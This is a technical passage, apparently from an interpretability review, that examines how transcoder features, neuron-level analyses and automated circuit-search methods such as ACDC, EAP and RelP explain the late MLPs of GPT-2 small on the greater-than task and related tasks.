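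The 24th feature, number 5315, causes the drop. The top three features raise some years and lower others, but feature 5315 raises all the years about equally. Dunefsky and colleagues suggest that this flatness might explain the drop. But flatness alone can't be the cause, because they compute probabilities over only the 100 year tokens, and an equal boost to every year doesn't change those probabilities.

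The small departures from flatness may matter. The feature may also disturb the heads and the MLP of layer 11, which read its output. Or it may write a large vector that makes the final layer norm scale down the differences between years. In the full transcoder, other features might offset any of these effects, but the test zeroes most of those features.

The plot also includes a curve with feature 5315 removed. Removing a feature after seeing that it hurts is a reasonable way to find the cause, but it favours the transcoder unless the researcher may also remove harmful neurons.

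Two other choices may favour the features. Ranking by variance ignores the size of a unit's output vector and its effect on the answer. Hanna and colleagues ranked neurons by the effect of patching them, and their top 24 might have scored higher than the 24 most variable. Zero ablation may also favour the features. The sparsity penalty doesn't apply to $b_{\text{dec}}$, so training can store much of the layer's average output there, where it presumably survives the ablation. The MLP was trained without a penalty that would shift its average output into its own constant, and setting 3,000 neurons to zero removes their average output too. Mean ablation would make the comparison fairer.

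The features' advantage is still plausible, because a clear triangle takes many neurons. But the test doesn't measure how sharp the cutoff is, so a handful of features may score high without producing a sharp cutoff at the start year.

### Goodfire's cross-layer transcoder

A cross-layer transcoder departs further from the model's own structure. Each feature reads the input of one MLP but can write to the output of that MLP and every later one, with a separate decoder vector for each. A feature in layer 8 can therefore help imitate MLPs 8, 9, 10 and 11.

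Goodfire trained such a transcoder for GPT-2 small to see whether it would recover the greater-than circuit. The study is undated, but the method it replicates was new in 2025. The transcoder has 49,152 features per layer, or 589,824 in all, with an average of 79 active. Goodfire reports 59% token accuracy, presumably the share of tokens for which the model's top prediction stays the same when the transcoder replaces all the MLPs.

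Goodfire chose features using a single prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". For each of the ten most likely next tokens, they took the 16 features that contributed most. They then drew heatmaps for these features over all start years and chose some of the clearest and most interesting to discuss.

| Feature | Start years for which it acts | Effect on output years |
|---|---|---|
| 425104 | all, with little variation | raises years above 12, especially above 60 |
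| 407684 | all, with little variation | raises years above about 15, lowers earlier ones |
| 451291 | most, with gaps | mainly raises years above 39 |
| 461858 | 6 to 14 | raises about 10 to 30, lowers later ones |
| 349410 | 11 only | raises years around 11 |
| 402486 | below 27 | raises early years, lowers later ones |
| 399423 | odd years | raises even years, lowers odd ones |
| 475549 | mostly those ending in 1 | raises years ending in 2 |

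The first two features raise the same years whether the war began in 1711 or 1790. Goodfire notes that feature 425104 would promote 62 after a start year of 90, and calls this lack of dependence on the input puzzling. It is less puzzling given how the heatmaps are built. Let $d_f^{(m)}$ be what feature $f$ writes to the output of layer $m$, and let $U_y$ be the unembedding vector for year $y$. The heatmap is

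$$T_f(s,y) = z_f(s)\,\sum_{m} d_f^{(m)} \cdot U_y.$$

Only $z_f(s)$ depends on the start year $s$, even after summing over several layers. The table therefore has rank one, like a single neuron's, so no individual feature could have moved its cutoff from 11 to 90. ReLU activations are never negative, so a feature that raises a year for one start year can't lower it for another.

This also affects Goodfire's comparison with the earlier study. A caption describes three neurons from Hanna and colleagues as demonstrating "clear greater-than behavior", although Hanna and colleagues deny that any single neuron does. Goodfire finds its own features somewhat less clean than the original results. It would be fairer to compare the summed heatmaps of many features with the summed heatmaps of the top 10 or 100 neurons.

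The features were chosen for mattering most on a single prompt, with the start year 1711, so they include some whose pattern changes at about 12 and some that act only for start years near 11. Goodfire suggests that other prompts would reveal similar features for other narrow ranges, and that combining several prompts might give a cleaner circuit.

The parity feature, 399423, ranked sixth out of 146 for its contribution to the answer 20. On ordinary text it fires most strongly just before the second half of a contrasting pair, as in "pros and cons", and Goodfire interprets it as a general feature for opposites. Another feature, 456115, raises multiples of five. Neither feature compares years, and both would barely affect the probability difference, because even numbers and multiples of five lie on both sides of every start year. If the model's neurons contain the same patterns, the ranking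 that Hanna and colleagues used would tend to miss them. Goodfire's evidence consists of attributions, heatmaps and text examples, so it doesn't yet show that the model itself depends on parity here.

The text examples are also evidence about whether the late MLPs store facts about years. Feature 407684 fires before large numbers of several kinds, including prices, percentages and measurements, which suggests something broader than a list of dates. But we would expect the same of a feature that promotes large numbers in general, without comparing them with anything. Feature 407684 behaves this way on the year prompts, which may be why its text examples look like comparison while its heatmap doesn't.

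### Which layer gets the credit

Cross-layer features complicate any claim about a particular MLP. Goodfire places feature 425104 in layer 8. If the features are numbered in layer order, with 49,152 per layer, all the features in the table are in layers 7 to 9, and none is in layers 10 or 11.

A layer 8 feature can write directly to the imitated output of MLP 10, and its heatmap sums what it writes to all four late layers. Computation that the real model performs in MLP 10 can therefore appear as a layer 8 feature. This may explain why the features seem to conflict with the patching results, in which MLP 10 had a much larger direct effect than MLP 8. Summing the decoder vectors may also explain why Goodfire's layer 8 features promote large years, whereas the real MLP 8 mostly marks the start year. A cross-layer transcoder is therefore a poor tool for determining what each late MLP does, although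 it may give a shorter description of the four together.

### Sparsity favours lookup tables

Goodfire remarks that narrow features such as 349410 look more like entries in a lookup table than the neurons do. The training loss could produce such features even if the model compared years on an ordered scale.

In the four-year example, threshold neurons and single-year neurons produce the same outputs, so the first term of the loss is zero for both. With threshold neurons, one, two and three neurons are active for start years 1, 2 and 3, and the activations add up to 6. With single-year neurons, only one is active for each start year, so the activations add up to 3 and the sparsity penalty is half as large.

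A transcoder that imitates a layer of threshold neurons would therefore tend to learn single-year features, as long as each year's input is distinct enough for one feature to detect it. The saving is far greater with 97 start years than with three. Single-year features in the transcoder are thus weak evidence that GPT-2 small itself uses a lookup table.

The same bias is useful for explaining individual prompts. Someone who wants to know which parts of a description apply to the prompt "1711" may prefer one feature that fires only on that prompt to eleven thresholds that have all been passed. The bias makes the explanation of each prompt shorter but the explanation of the task longer.

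### The case for neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues doubt that replacing neurons with learned features is necessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they argue that earlier work underestimated neurons because many comparisons used the MLP's output vector instead of the neurons' activations. Using the activations, they found circuits about 100 times smaller.

Their main task is subject-verb agreement, such as continuing "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" rather than "has". They scored each unit on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the highest-scoring units, replaced the others with their average values and tested the model on 40 new pairs. Their scoring method, RelP, treats the model's nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers on each prompt, then uses the gradient to calculate how much each unit contributes. With RelP, about 200 neurons nearly matched the full model's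 performance, and circuits of neurons were about as sparse as circuits of sparse autoencoder features.

They also traced how a model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The search returned 257 neurons. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, changing the group's activations changed the model's top prediction. Scaling a single neuron from the "say a capital" group switched the answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 questions.

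The agreement experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, with further tests on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The studies of capitals, addition, antonyms and user modelling used the instruction-tuned Llama model. None of the experiments used GPT-2 small or the greater-than task.

The difference in architecture may matter. Llama and Gemma have gated MLPs, in which each neuron's activation is the product of two readings of the input, whereas GPT-2's neurons have one reading and no gate. Arora and colleagues suggest that gating may have allowed models to represent more concepts without losing sparsity. Haider and colleagues kept about 1,900 neurons in GPT-2's late MLPs for greater-than, nearly ten times as many as sufficed for agreement in all of a much larger model. The tasks and selection methods differ too much to attribute this gap to the architecture, but the comparison gives no reason to assume that the Llama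 result carries over to GPT-2.

The comparison is also with sparse autoencoders, whereas the MLP 10 experiment used a transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) address that gap in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, which examines 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They checked whether each feature's encoder and decoder vectors point in nearly the same directions as the input and output weights of a single neuron.

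Many transcoder features correspond to individual neurons. Such features are a small part of most dictionaries, but they fire far more often than the others. In the late layers of the Gemma models, they account for between 58% and 83% of all feature activations, with the highest share in the largest model.

Shabalin and Piotrowski argue that these are also the features to trust, because they change less between training runs than the others do. In their smallest dictionary, with 32,000 features, about 9,800 recurred in a second run, and 7,600 of those matched a neuron. In a dictionary of a million features, 22,000 recurred but only 10,500 of those matched a neuron, so about half of the recurring features were not copies of single neurons.

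Transcoder features did better than neurons on some tests and worse on others. When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons and added one trained linear correction, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original than with transcoders. Without the correction, the neurons did badly. Transcoders reproduced the MLP's output vector more accurately. They also isolated specific two-word phrases much better. The chosen transcoder feature fired on the right phrase 76% of the time, while the chosen neuron almost never did. A neuron's strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as a feature's, but its weaker ones were more mixed.

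The matching test for MLP 10 would need only the public weights. If the three most variable transcoder features match single neurons, the dispute over units hardly matters for this layer, and the clearer pictures come from better selection. If they don't, the features combine neurons, and a researcher can try to find out how.

### An explanation of the MLP or of an imitation

The main objection to features is that they belong to another network, the transcoder. The MLP's real output is $\text{MLP}(x) = \text{TC}(x) + \varepsilon(x)$, and the features explain only $\text{TC}(x)$. Arora and colleagues prefer neurons partly for this reason, since the neurons' contributions sum exactly to the MLP's output.

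In GPT-2 small, the errors are sometimes large enough to change the explanation of a late layer. Dunefsky and colleagues measured the activations of two features of the MLP 8 transcoder, first on the original model's input to MLP 8 and then with transcoders replacing all the earlier MLPs.

| Feature | Prompt | Earlier MLPs original | Earlier MLPs replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 235 | "He was caught" | 20.0 | 16.5 |
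| 235 | "He caught the ball" | 0.8 | 9.0 |
| 355 | "(Leisman, 1976;" | 12.5 | 4.9 |
| 355 | "(Leisman 1976;" | 12.1 | 4.9 |

On the original input, feature 235 responds about 25 times as strongly to the passive "was caught" as to the active "caught". When transcoders replace MLPs 0 to 7, the ratio falls below two, so the transcoders mostly lose a grammatical distinction that the real MLPs provide. Feature 355 keeps its pattern with the transcoders, but responds less than half as strongly.

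*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) turns this kind of comparison into a general test with three cases: replacing a single MLP with an imitation, replacing all of them while giving each the original model's input, and replacing all of them and letting the errors build up. An imitation that computed what each MLP computes would score about the same in all three. The greater-than comparison replaced only MLP 10, so its transcoder received the original model's input. Even in this mild test, the full transcoder fell short of the real layer.

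One answer from defenders of features is to add the error back. For a given prompt, a researcher can freeze the attention patterns and layer norms and add the missing $\varepsilon(x)$ to each layer. The combined model then matches the original exactly, as the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains. But this match is guaranteed by construction. Even a transcoder with no features would achieve it, because the error term would supply each layer's entire output. Without the error term, the same review reports, the top prediction agrees with the original model's on only about half of the prompts. Goodfire's 59% is similar. Adding the error back shows how much of a result the features leave unexplained, but it doesn't make them more faithful.

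Another answer is that every readable explanation leaves something out. A list of the top ten neurons in MLP 10 omits 3,062 others, and the summed heatmap of those ten is imperfect too. This is a fair reply to anyone who compares a short list of features with the exact sum over all neurons. However, the missing neurons are parts of the model that a researcher can add one by one to see what changes, while the transcoder's error is a vector without parts, although Dunefsky and colleagues propose including it in circuit diagrams as a separate node.

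A more practical reply is to treat features as hypotheses and test them on the real layer. If a transcoder feature with encoder $e_j$ and decoder $d_j$ describes the layer correctly, moving the MLP's input a little along $e_j$ should move its output along $d_j$. Shabalin and Piotrowski ran a related check in a Gemma model, comparing how the transcoder and the real MLP respond to small input changes. The features that matched neurons agreed fairly well with the MLP, but the rest agreed much less. So features can help reproduce the layer's output without responding to input changes as the layer does.

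The evidence suggests that transcoder features partly explain MLP 10. A few of them carry enough information about the start year to restore most of the probability difference when the rest of the original model is kept. They also give a testable account of what head 9.1 contributes, which the neuron heatmaps don't. They have not shown how MLP 10's own neurons divide up the years, and the loss used to train them doesn't require them to.

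Two measurements would show how much the imitation matters for this task. The first is a heatmap of the error, made by applying the logit lens to $\varepsilon(x)$ for every start year. If its rows barely differed from one another, the features would account for nearly all of the layer's direct comparison. If the rows had steps that moved with the start year, the transcoder would have missed part of the comparison. The second is to move the real MLP 10's input along the encoder vector of one of the top three features and check whether the logits for later years rise as that feature's decoder vector predicts.

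## Finding late MLPs by automated circuit search

Hanna, Liu and Variengien found the late MLPs of the greater-than circuit by hand, deciding after each round of patching which components to trace next. Programs can now automate this kind of search and test every connection by the same rule. The results for MLPs 8 to 11 still depend on how the researcher divides up the model and how the program measures a connection's effect.

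### An MLP layer as one node

A search program represents the model as a graph. The nodes are usually the token embeddings, the 144 heads, the 12 MLPs and the logits. An edge runs from each node to every later node that reads its output. A head reads the residual stream three times, for its queries, keys and values, so each earlier node has three edges to it. With these nodes, GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024, *Have Faith in Faithfulness*).

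Only 766 of these edges, or 2.4%, have a late MLP at either end. Of those 766, 546 lead into MLPs 8 to 11, 216 lead from them to later heads, and four lead from them to the logits. A program can therefore score well on edges overall and still be wrong about the late MLPs.

Because each MLP layer is one node, the program also has to keep or remove all 3,072 of its neurons together. If it removes the edge from head 9.1 to MLP 10, it changes the input of every neuron in MLP 10. *MechRL* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to train a program to prune GPT-2 small's graph, uses the same nodes and calls this level of detail a modelling choice. A graph with a node for each neuron would have over 600 million edges just between neurons.

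### Removing connections one at a time

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, a program that starts with the full graph and removes edges. It removes an edge by path patching, with values from an alternative prompt such as an 01-input. It usually measures how much this changes the predictions by KL divergence, which is zero when the pruned graph and the full model make identical predictions and grows as their predictions move apart.

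1. Sort the nodes so that the logits come first and the embeddings last.
2. At the current node, remove one incoming edge and measure how much the KL divergence rises.
3. If the rise is below a chosen threshold $\tau$, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise, put it back.
4. Do the same for the node's other incoming edges, then move on to the next node.

ACDC tests each edge on a model from which it may have already removed other edges, so the order of the tests can affect the result. Suppose MLPs 9 and 11 both wrote the same signal to the logits and one copy were enough. ACDC works from later layers to earlier ones, so it would remove MLP 11's edge without damage and then keep MLP 9's, because no other copy was left. The opposite order would keep MLP 11's edge instead. Conmy and colleagues saw an effect of order in one of their experiments.

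Small increases in divergence can also add up. In the main run on the name task, $\tau$ was 0.0575, so twenty removals that each raised the divergence by 0.05 would all be allowed, and together they would raise it by 1.0. The name circuit found by hand has a divergence of only 0.44.

### What ACDC recovers

On greater-than, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of them in the hand-found circuit, which has 262 edges in the version that Conmy and colleagues used as a reference. The kept edges include a path from MLP 0 through heads in the middle layers to the late MLPs. Conmy and colleagues report that ACDC found all five types of component in the circuit, but it could have done so without keeping all four late MLPs.

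This clean result also comes from an unreliable setting. For this run, ACDC used the probability difference instead of KL divergence. Across all thresholds, ACDC's area under the ROC curve is 0.461 with the probability difference and 0.853 with KL divergence. Chance would be 0.5, although Conmy and colleagues draw their curves pessimistically between thresholds, which lowers the areas.

On the name task, ACDC found nine heads, all among the 26 in the published circuit. Scoring its choice of MLPs was harder because Wang and colleagues had kept the MLPs active without deciding which ones belonged in the circuit. Conmy and colleagues therefore used a reference circuit of 1,041 edges that included every connection between the MLPs and the 26 heads.

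A head in layer $l$ has $3l$ edges from earlier MLPs and $12-l$ edges to later ones. For the 26 heads, this comes to about 690 edges, or two thirds of the reference. ACDC therefore scores higher for keeping the edge from head 9.9 to MLP 10 and lower for removing it, whether or not that edge matters. Its area of 0.869 on this task partly measures agreement with this convention.

ACDC also tends to miss components that make the model worse at the task. When it used the logit difference, it didn't find the negative name movers at any threshold, because removing them improves the score. When it used KL divergence, it found them only at a much lower threshold, in a graph of 443 edges that also contained heads outside the published circuit. If a late MLP lowers the logit difference, ACDC could miss it too.

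### Estimating every edge from one gradient

ACDC has to run the model again for each edge it tests. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, proposed edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effects of all edges at once. For an edge from node $u$ to node $v$, the estimated change in the metric $L$ is

$$\Delta L \approx (z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \nabla_v L.$$

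Here $z_u$ is the sender's output on the original prompt and $z'_u$ is its output on the alternative prompt. The gradient $\nabla_v L$ is the rate at which the metric changes with a very small change in the receiver's input. The estimate assumes that this rate stays constant all the way to the alternative value.

The program runs the model once on each prompt and calculates the gradients in one backward pass. All the edges into a node share one gradient, because the node's input is the sum of the senders' outputs. The program keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores, so it can keep harmful components too.

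Edge attribution patching (EAP) can't use KL divergence as its metric, because KL divergence is at its minimum on the original prompt. The gradient there is zero, so every edge would score zero.

On two of three tasks, EAP matched the hand-found circuits better than ACDC did. Its estimates for individual edges were much less accurate, explaining only 27% of the variation in exact patching results ($R^2 = 0.27$). Syed and colleagues made this comparison on a small model that completes Python docstrings and has no MLPs, so the errors came entirely from other parts of the network. In models with MLPs, GELU neurons can add more error.

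### A neuron that switches on

Suppose a neuron's input is −3 on the original prompt and 2 on the alternative. GELU turns −3 into about −0.004 and 2 into about 1.954, so the activation rises by 1.96. At −3 the GELU curve is almost flat, with a gradient of −0.012. Multiplying this gradient by the input change of 5 gives a predicted change of −0.06, which has the wrong sign and is about a thirtieth of the size of the true change.

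Swapping the prompts makes EAP overestimate the change instead. The gradient at 2 is 1.085, which predicts a fall of 5.43, but the actual fall is 1.96. EAP can therefore underrate an MLP whose neurons switch on under patching and overrate one whose neurons switch off. A layer's score combines such errors from thousands of neurons, and they may partly cancel.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov address this problem by averaging the gradient over several points between the two prompts. They call the method EAP-IG, after integrated gradients, an existing technique for measuring how much each input contributes to a prediction. With $s$ and $s'$ for the token embeddings of the original and alternative prompts, the score is

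$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(s' + \tfrac{k}{m}(s - s')\right).$$

They use $m = 5$. The same averaging can be tried on the single neuron, by moving its input from 2 to −3 in equal steps:

| Inputs at which the gradient is taken | Predicted change |
|---|---|
| −3 only, as in EAP | −0.06 |
| 1, 0, −1, −2 and −3 | 1.40 |
| 50 evenly spaced points | 1.90 |
| −3 and 2 only | 2.68 |
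| True change | 1.96 |

Five points recover most of the change because some of them fall where the neuron is active. Using more points brings the average closer to the true change.

The example is more favorable to EAP-IG than a real model would be, because EAP-IG blends the token embeddings rather than the neuron's input. On the year task, the model receives a mixture of the embeddings for "32" and "01", and the input to a neuron in MLP 10 won't necessarily move evenly from one value to the other. The score for an edge therefore won't necessarily approach the exact patching effect, even with many steps.

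The published results are also mixed. Across six tasks, EAP-IG's total error was about as large as EAP's, but its scores always correlated better with exact patching, at above 0.8. For greater-than, small EAP-IG circuits were about 0.1 more faithful than small EAP circuits, on a scale from 0 for the alternative prompt to 1 for the full model. For the name task, circuits from both methods levelled off at about 0.6 when the program used the logit difference, while circuits based on exact patching quickly passed 0.8.

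Averaging the gradients from just the original and alternative prompts did almost as well as EAP-IG and was clearly worse only on subject-verb agreement. Most of the benefit may therefore come from including a gradient computed at a point other than the original prompt.

### Gradient errors at the late MLPs

*RelP* (2025) measures the problem at MLP outputs directly. The study compares exact patching with two estimates for whole components on 100 name-task prompts. One is attribution patching, the gradient method behind EAP, and the other is relevance patching (RelP), the method with fixed multipliers that Arora and colleagues used to score neurons. The correlations with exact patching in GPT-2 small are:

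| Component outputs | Attribution patching | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.979 | 0.962 |
| MLP | 0.195 | 0.992 |
| Residual stream | 0.753 | 0.968 |

The ordinary gradient is as good as RelP for attention outputs, but it is nearly useless for identifying which MLP outputs matter. Its correlation for MLP outputs is higher in GPT-2 medium, at 0.551, but still far below RelP's 0.993.

This is strong evidence against using plain gradients to rank MLPs on the name task, but it doesn't show that the estimates for MLPs 8 to 11 are bad. Errors in an MLP's gradient estimate come only from the components after it. MLP 11 affects the logit difference only through the final layer norm, so its estimate should be nearly right. Most of the errors probably come from earlier layers. MLP 0 has by far the largest effect on this task, and a badly wrong estimate for it alone could ruin the correlation.

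RelP's advantage is also hard to explain with the GELU example. If the fixed multiplier is GELU's output divided by its input, it is 0.00135 at −3, which gives a predicted change of 0.007. This has the right sign but is still far below the actual change of 1.96. Perhaps few important neurons make such large jumps, or most of the benefit comes from other nonlinear steps, such as layer norm.

On the year task, even a direct edge to the logits poses a problem, because the probability difference levels off when the model is confident. A rough calculation from the hand-measured direct effects shows how much this matters. Suppose again that those drops are percentage points and that all the probability goes to two-digit years. If each patch shifts the log-odds of a valid year, the gradient at 81.7% predicts these drops:

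| Late MLP | Exact drop, direct path | Drop predicted from the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| MLP 8 | 14 | 11 |
| MLP 9 | 28 | 18 |
| MLP 10 | 56 | 29 |

The gradient underestimates the effect of patching MLP 10 the most, by almost half, because this patch moves the output furthest from the model's original, confident prediction. The three layers keep the same order, so a program that only ranks edges might still select them correctly.

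A researcher interested only in the late MLPs can avoid these estimates by patching all 766 edges exactly. This takes 766 extra runs per set of prompts, which is little compute for a model this small.

### How scoring can leave out the MLPs

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov left the MLPs out when they measured how well EAP-IG recovers the hand-found name circuit, because the published circuit doesn't include them. Conmy and colleagues had included all twelve, so under their convention a search program scores higher if it keeps MLP 10's connections to the circuit's heads. When the MLPs are left out, keeping those connections doesn't affect the score. Neither score shows whether MLP 10 contributes to the name task.

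More recent checks can also miss errors in the late MLPs. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, validates six search algorithms on this task in GPT-2 small by comparing their top-scoring heads with the published classes of heads. An algorithm could therefore get every late MLP wrong without lowering its overlap score. The toolkit also runs patching and ablation tests, which don't depend on the published list.

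High overlap doesn't guarantee a working circuit either. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov took the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the published name circuit's nodes and found that its faithfulness was 0%. The equivalent circuit for greater-than reached 51%. Their test ablates every edge outside the circuit, including those to and from MLPs, whereas Wang and colleagues got 87% with all MLPs running. The 0% score still isn't evidence about the late MLPs in particular, because the missing edges could be anywhere. For subject-verb agreement, EAP failed largely because it missed the edge from the embeddings to MLP 0.

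The circuit track of *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, measures the faithfulness of circuits at a range of sizes and takes the area under the resulting curve. This avoids having to decide which MLPs belong in a reference circuit. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that in the competition built on the benchmark, methods that combined several searches or filtered out components with unstable effects did particularly well. But the area summarizes a whole series of circuits in one number, so two methods could get the same area with different late MLPs. Anyone interested in these layers has to look at the selected edges.

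### A search that could not select an MLP

In *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, O'Neill and Bui searched for circuits without patching or gradients. They collected the outputs of all 144 heads on ten prompts, half of which had no correct answer. They averaged each output over the token positions, trained a small sparse autoencoder on the averages and labelled each output with its most active feature. They counted a head as part of the circuit if enough of its labels appeared only on prompts with a correct answer.

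The autoencoder never receives an MLP's output, so the search could not select MLPs. For the greater-than task, it selected 29 heads, while the version of the hand-found circuit that O'Neill and Bui used has nine. Several of the extra heads are in layers 10 and 11, where Hanna, Liu and Variengien had attributed the work to MLPs. O'Neill and Bui acknowledge that these heads may only appear to do what the MLPs mostly do.

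MLPs 8 and 9 add their outputs to the residual stream before a head in layer 10 reads it. If those outputs differ between the two kinds of prompt, the head's output may differ too, even if no later component uses it. The difference may also not involve comparing years, because the prompts without a correct answer end in an impossible century, as in "from 2024 to 19", and a head could get distinctive labels just by responding to the century. When O'Neill and Bui plotted the features of a similar autoencoder, the centuries separated almost perfectly, but the order of the years was much noisier.

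The 29 heads reach a probability difference of 76.5%, close to the full model's 77.0%, while the nine heads reach 71.3%. But every MLP stays active, as in the retest by Hsu and colleagues, so both scores include the effects of MLPs 8 to 11. The 20 extra heads together add about five points, and it isn't clear whether the ones in layers 10 and 11 account for any of that gain. Removing only those heads from the 29 would show how much they contribute.

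One advantage of the method over ACDC is that it found both negative name movers on the name task, because it doesn't select heads for improving a score. O'Neill and Bui suggest extending it to feed-forward layers, where it might also flag a late MLP that works against the correct answer. Researchers would still need patching to confirm that the model's answer depends on that MLP, since the labels show only that a component's output differs between prompts.

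## Late MLPs in other GPT-2 small circuits

In the name task the answer is already in the prompt, while in the year task the model has to produce a number that isn't. This suggests that the two main circuits differ because attention heads can copy a token by themselves, but the model needs the late MLPs to produce a new one. Studies of other tasks in GPT-2 small that tested the MLPs offer a partial check on this explanation.

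### Three-letter acronyms

García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, studied prompts like "The Chief Executive Officer (", which the model should continue with "CEO", one letter at a time. To rule out memorised acronyms, they built 800 new ones from random nouns, such as WVZ for "Wreck Vibe Zipper". Their metric, the logit of the right letter minus the highest logit of any other capital letter, averages 2.22.

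Their circuit has eight heads. Four "letter movers" (8.11, 9.9, 10.10 and 11.4) attend to the first letter of the current word and write it. Heads 1.0, 2.2, 4.11 and 5.8 help carry information about the previous word. Head 9.9 is also a name mover. Head 8.11 delivers an answer in this task, but in the greater-than circuit it supplies the start year to a late MLP, MLP 8.

García-Carrasco and colleagues tested both heads and MLPs for this circuit. They changed the current word, patched individual heads and MLPs with their values on the changed prompt, and found that the MLPs were not relevant. They had expected this because the task is mostly moving information between positions. They give no figures for any MLP, so it isn't clear how small the effects were. Patching layers one at a time could also miss MLPs that compensate for one another.

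The test of the finished circuit adds little evidence about the MLPs. The logit difference rose from below zero to the full model's level as the eight heads were restored, with average values replacing what was outside the circuit. One passage describes ablating every component outside the circuit, but others describe ablating every head outside it, so the MLPs may have been running throughout.

### Copy suppression by head 10.7

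Head 10.7 is one of the two negative name movers in the name circuit. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studies this one head across ordinary web text, rather than a circuit for one task. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends back to the first "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except this kind of suppression, 76.9% of its direct effect on the model's predictions remained.

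Most of head 10.7's effect on the model's loss reaches the logits directly, without passing through MLP 10, MLP 11 or the heads of layer 11. McDougall and colleagues ablated the indirect routes together, so they did not measure either MLP's contribution separately. Head 11.10, the other negative name mover, accounts for up to half of the indirect effect.

McDougall and colleagues also asked why head 10.7 attends to one name more than the other in the name task. The main contributions come from name movers 9.6 and 9.9 at the last position and from MLP 0 at the names, so MLPs 8 and 9 have no large direct effect on where the head attends in that task. On other text, MLPs 8 and 9 could help produce the prediction that the head suppresses, but they report no ablation that would show this.

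### Continuing numbers, number words and months

The task most similar to greater-than is sequence continuation. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (Lan, Torr and Barez, 2023) uses prompts that list several people and their birth months in calendar order, then break off at "Madison was born in". If the last month mentioned is April, the model should continue with "May". Two matching tasks replace the months with numerals or number words. The metric is the logit of the next item in the sequence minus the logit of the last item in the prompt, here "May" minus "April".

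They began with all 144 heads and 12 MLPs and removed one component at a time, sweeping from the last layer to the first and back. They left a component out if the circuit still had at least 80% of the full model's logit difference. To ablate a component, they replaced its output with its average over prompts with scrambled sequences, such as "8 1 4" for "1 2 3". As with the 01-inputs, this preserves whatever an MLP does to make the model predict a number at all.

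Lan and colleagues also removed each MLP from the otherwise intact model. The logit difference fell by these amounts:

| Late MLP | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP 8 | 25% | 43% | 41% |
| MLP 9 | 71% | 84% | 84% |
| MLP 10 | 33% | 42% | 33% |
| MLP 11 | 21% | 25% | 20% |

MLP 9 has by far the largest effect of the four. (The study's main text gives the drop in performance from removing it as more than 90%, which doesn't match the study's table.) Only MLP 0 has effects of similar size. For numerals, removing any one of MLPs 1 to 7 lowers performance by at most 16%, so the late layers stand out clearly. The contrast is weaker for number words, where removing MLP 4 lowers performance by 49%.

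These are total effects, so the 71% for MLP 9 includes its indirect effects through MLPs 10 and 11 and the attention heads in the last two layers. They can't be compared directly with the greater-than figures, where MLP 10 had the largest direct effect.

A very small difference in score can decide whether a late MLP is included in one of these circuits. The search tests MLP 11 first, on the full model. If the table reflects the same kind of ablation, removing MLP 11 leaves 79% of the score for numerals and 80.5% for months. The 80% rule would then keep MLP 11 in the numerals circuit and drop it from the months circuit, although it matters about equally in both.

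### Head 9.1 and MLP 9

Lan and colleagues propose that heads 1.5 and 4.4 detect members of a sequence, head 7.11 carries this information to the last position, and head 9.1 attends to the most recent member. MLP 9 then does most of the computation that finds the next member. Their evidence for this last step comes from the ablations and from applying the logit lens to the residual stream layer by layer. On 1,531 of 1,536 numeral prompts, the top token changes at MLP 9 from the last member of the sequence to the next one. The same change occurs on 97% of the month prompts and 91% of the number-word prompts.

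There is one printed reading per layer, labelled by MLP. The heads of layer 9 also write to the stream between the readings for MLP 8 and MLP 9, so the switch could be partly due to head 9.1. On a prompt with the sequence 2, 3, 4, 5, the right answer, 6, was already in second place after MLP 8, when the top tokens were 5, 6 and 4. After MLP 9, they were 6, 5 and 7.

Head 9.1 can produce the next number by itself. Lan and colleagues passed the vectors for single numbers through the head's weights and the unembedding. For numerals from 1 to 97, the next number was among the top five tokens 87% of the time, compared with 3% for an average head. But removing head 9.1 from the full model lowers performance on numerals by only 9%, far less than removing MLP 9 does. Lan and colleagues suggest that the head may just boost the answer or act as a backup.

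Months look different because head 9.1, given a month, sometimes writes the next rank, such as "third" for "February", but not the next month. Yet removing the head reduces the logit difference on months by 44%. A later component presumably turns its output into the name of a month, and MLP 9, which runs immediately after it, is an obvious candidate. Measuring how much of this effect passes through MLP 9 would test this.

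MLPs 10 and 11 may help put the answer in the right form. After "six seven eight nine", the top token is "10" at MLP 9 and becomes "ten" only at MLP 11. Lan and colleagues conclude that MLP 9 does more than store next members and that the work may be spread over several components. They didn't examine any neurons.

Head 10.7 is also in the months circuit, where removing it reduces the logit difference by 13%. The head therefore raises the logit difference here, though it lowers it in the name task. This fits copy suppression, because the wrong answer in the months metric is a month that has already appeared in the prompt.

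### Parts shared with greater-than

Lan and colleagues mention a few overlaps with greater-than, and more differences, but don't list them. The published lists of heads allow a comparison:

| Head | Where it sends information in greater-than | Drop when removed from the sequence circuits |
|---|---|---|
| 9.1 | MLP 9 | 28–43% |
| 8.8 | MLP 8 | 10–15% |
| 8.11 | MLP 8 | 11%, number words only |
| 7.10 | MLP 8 | 6%, months only |
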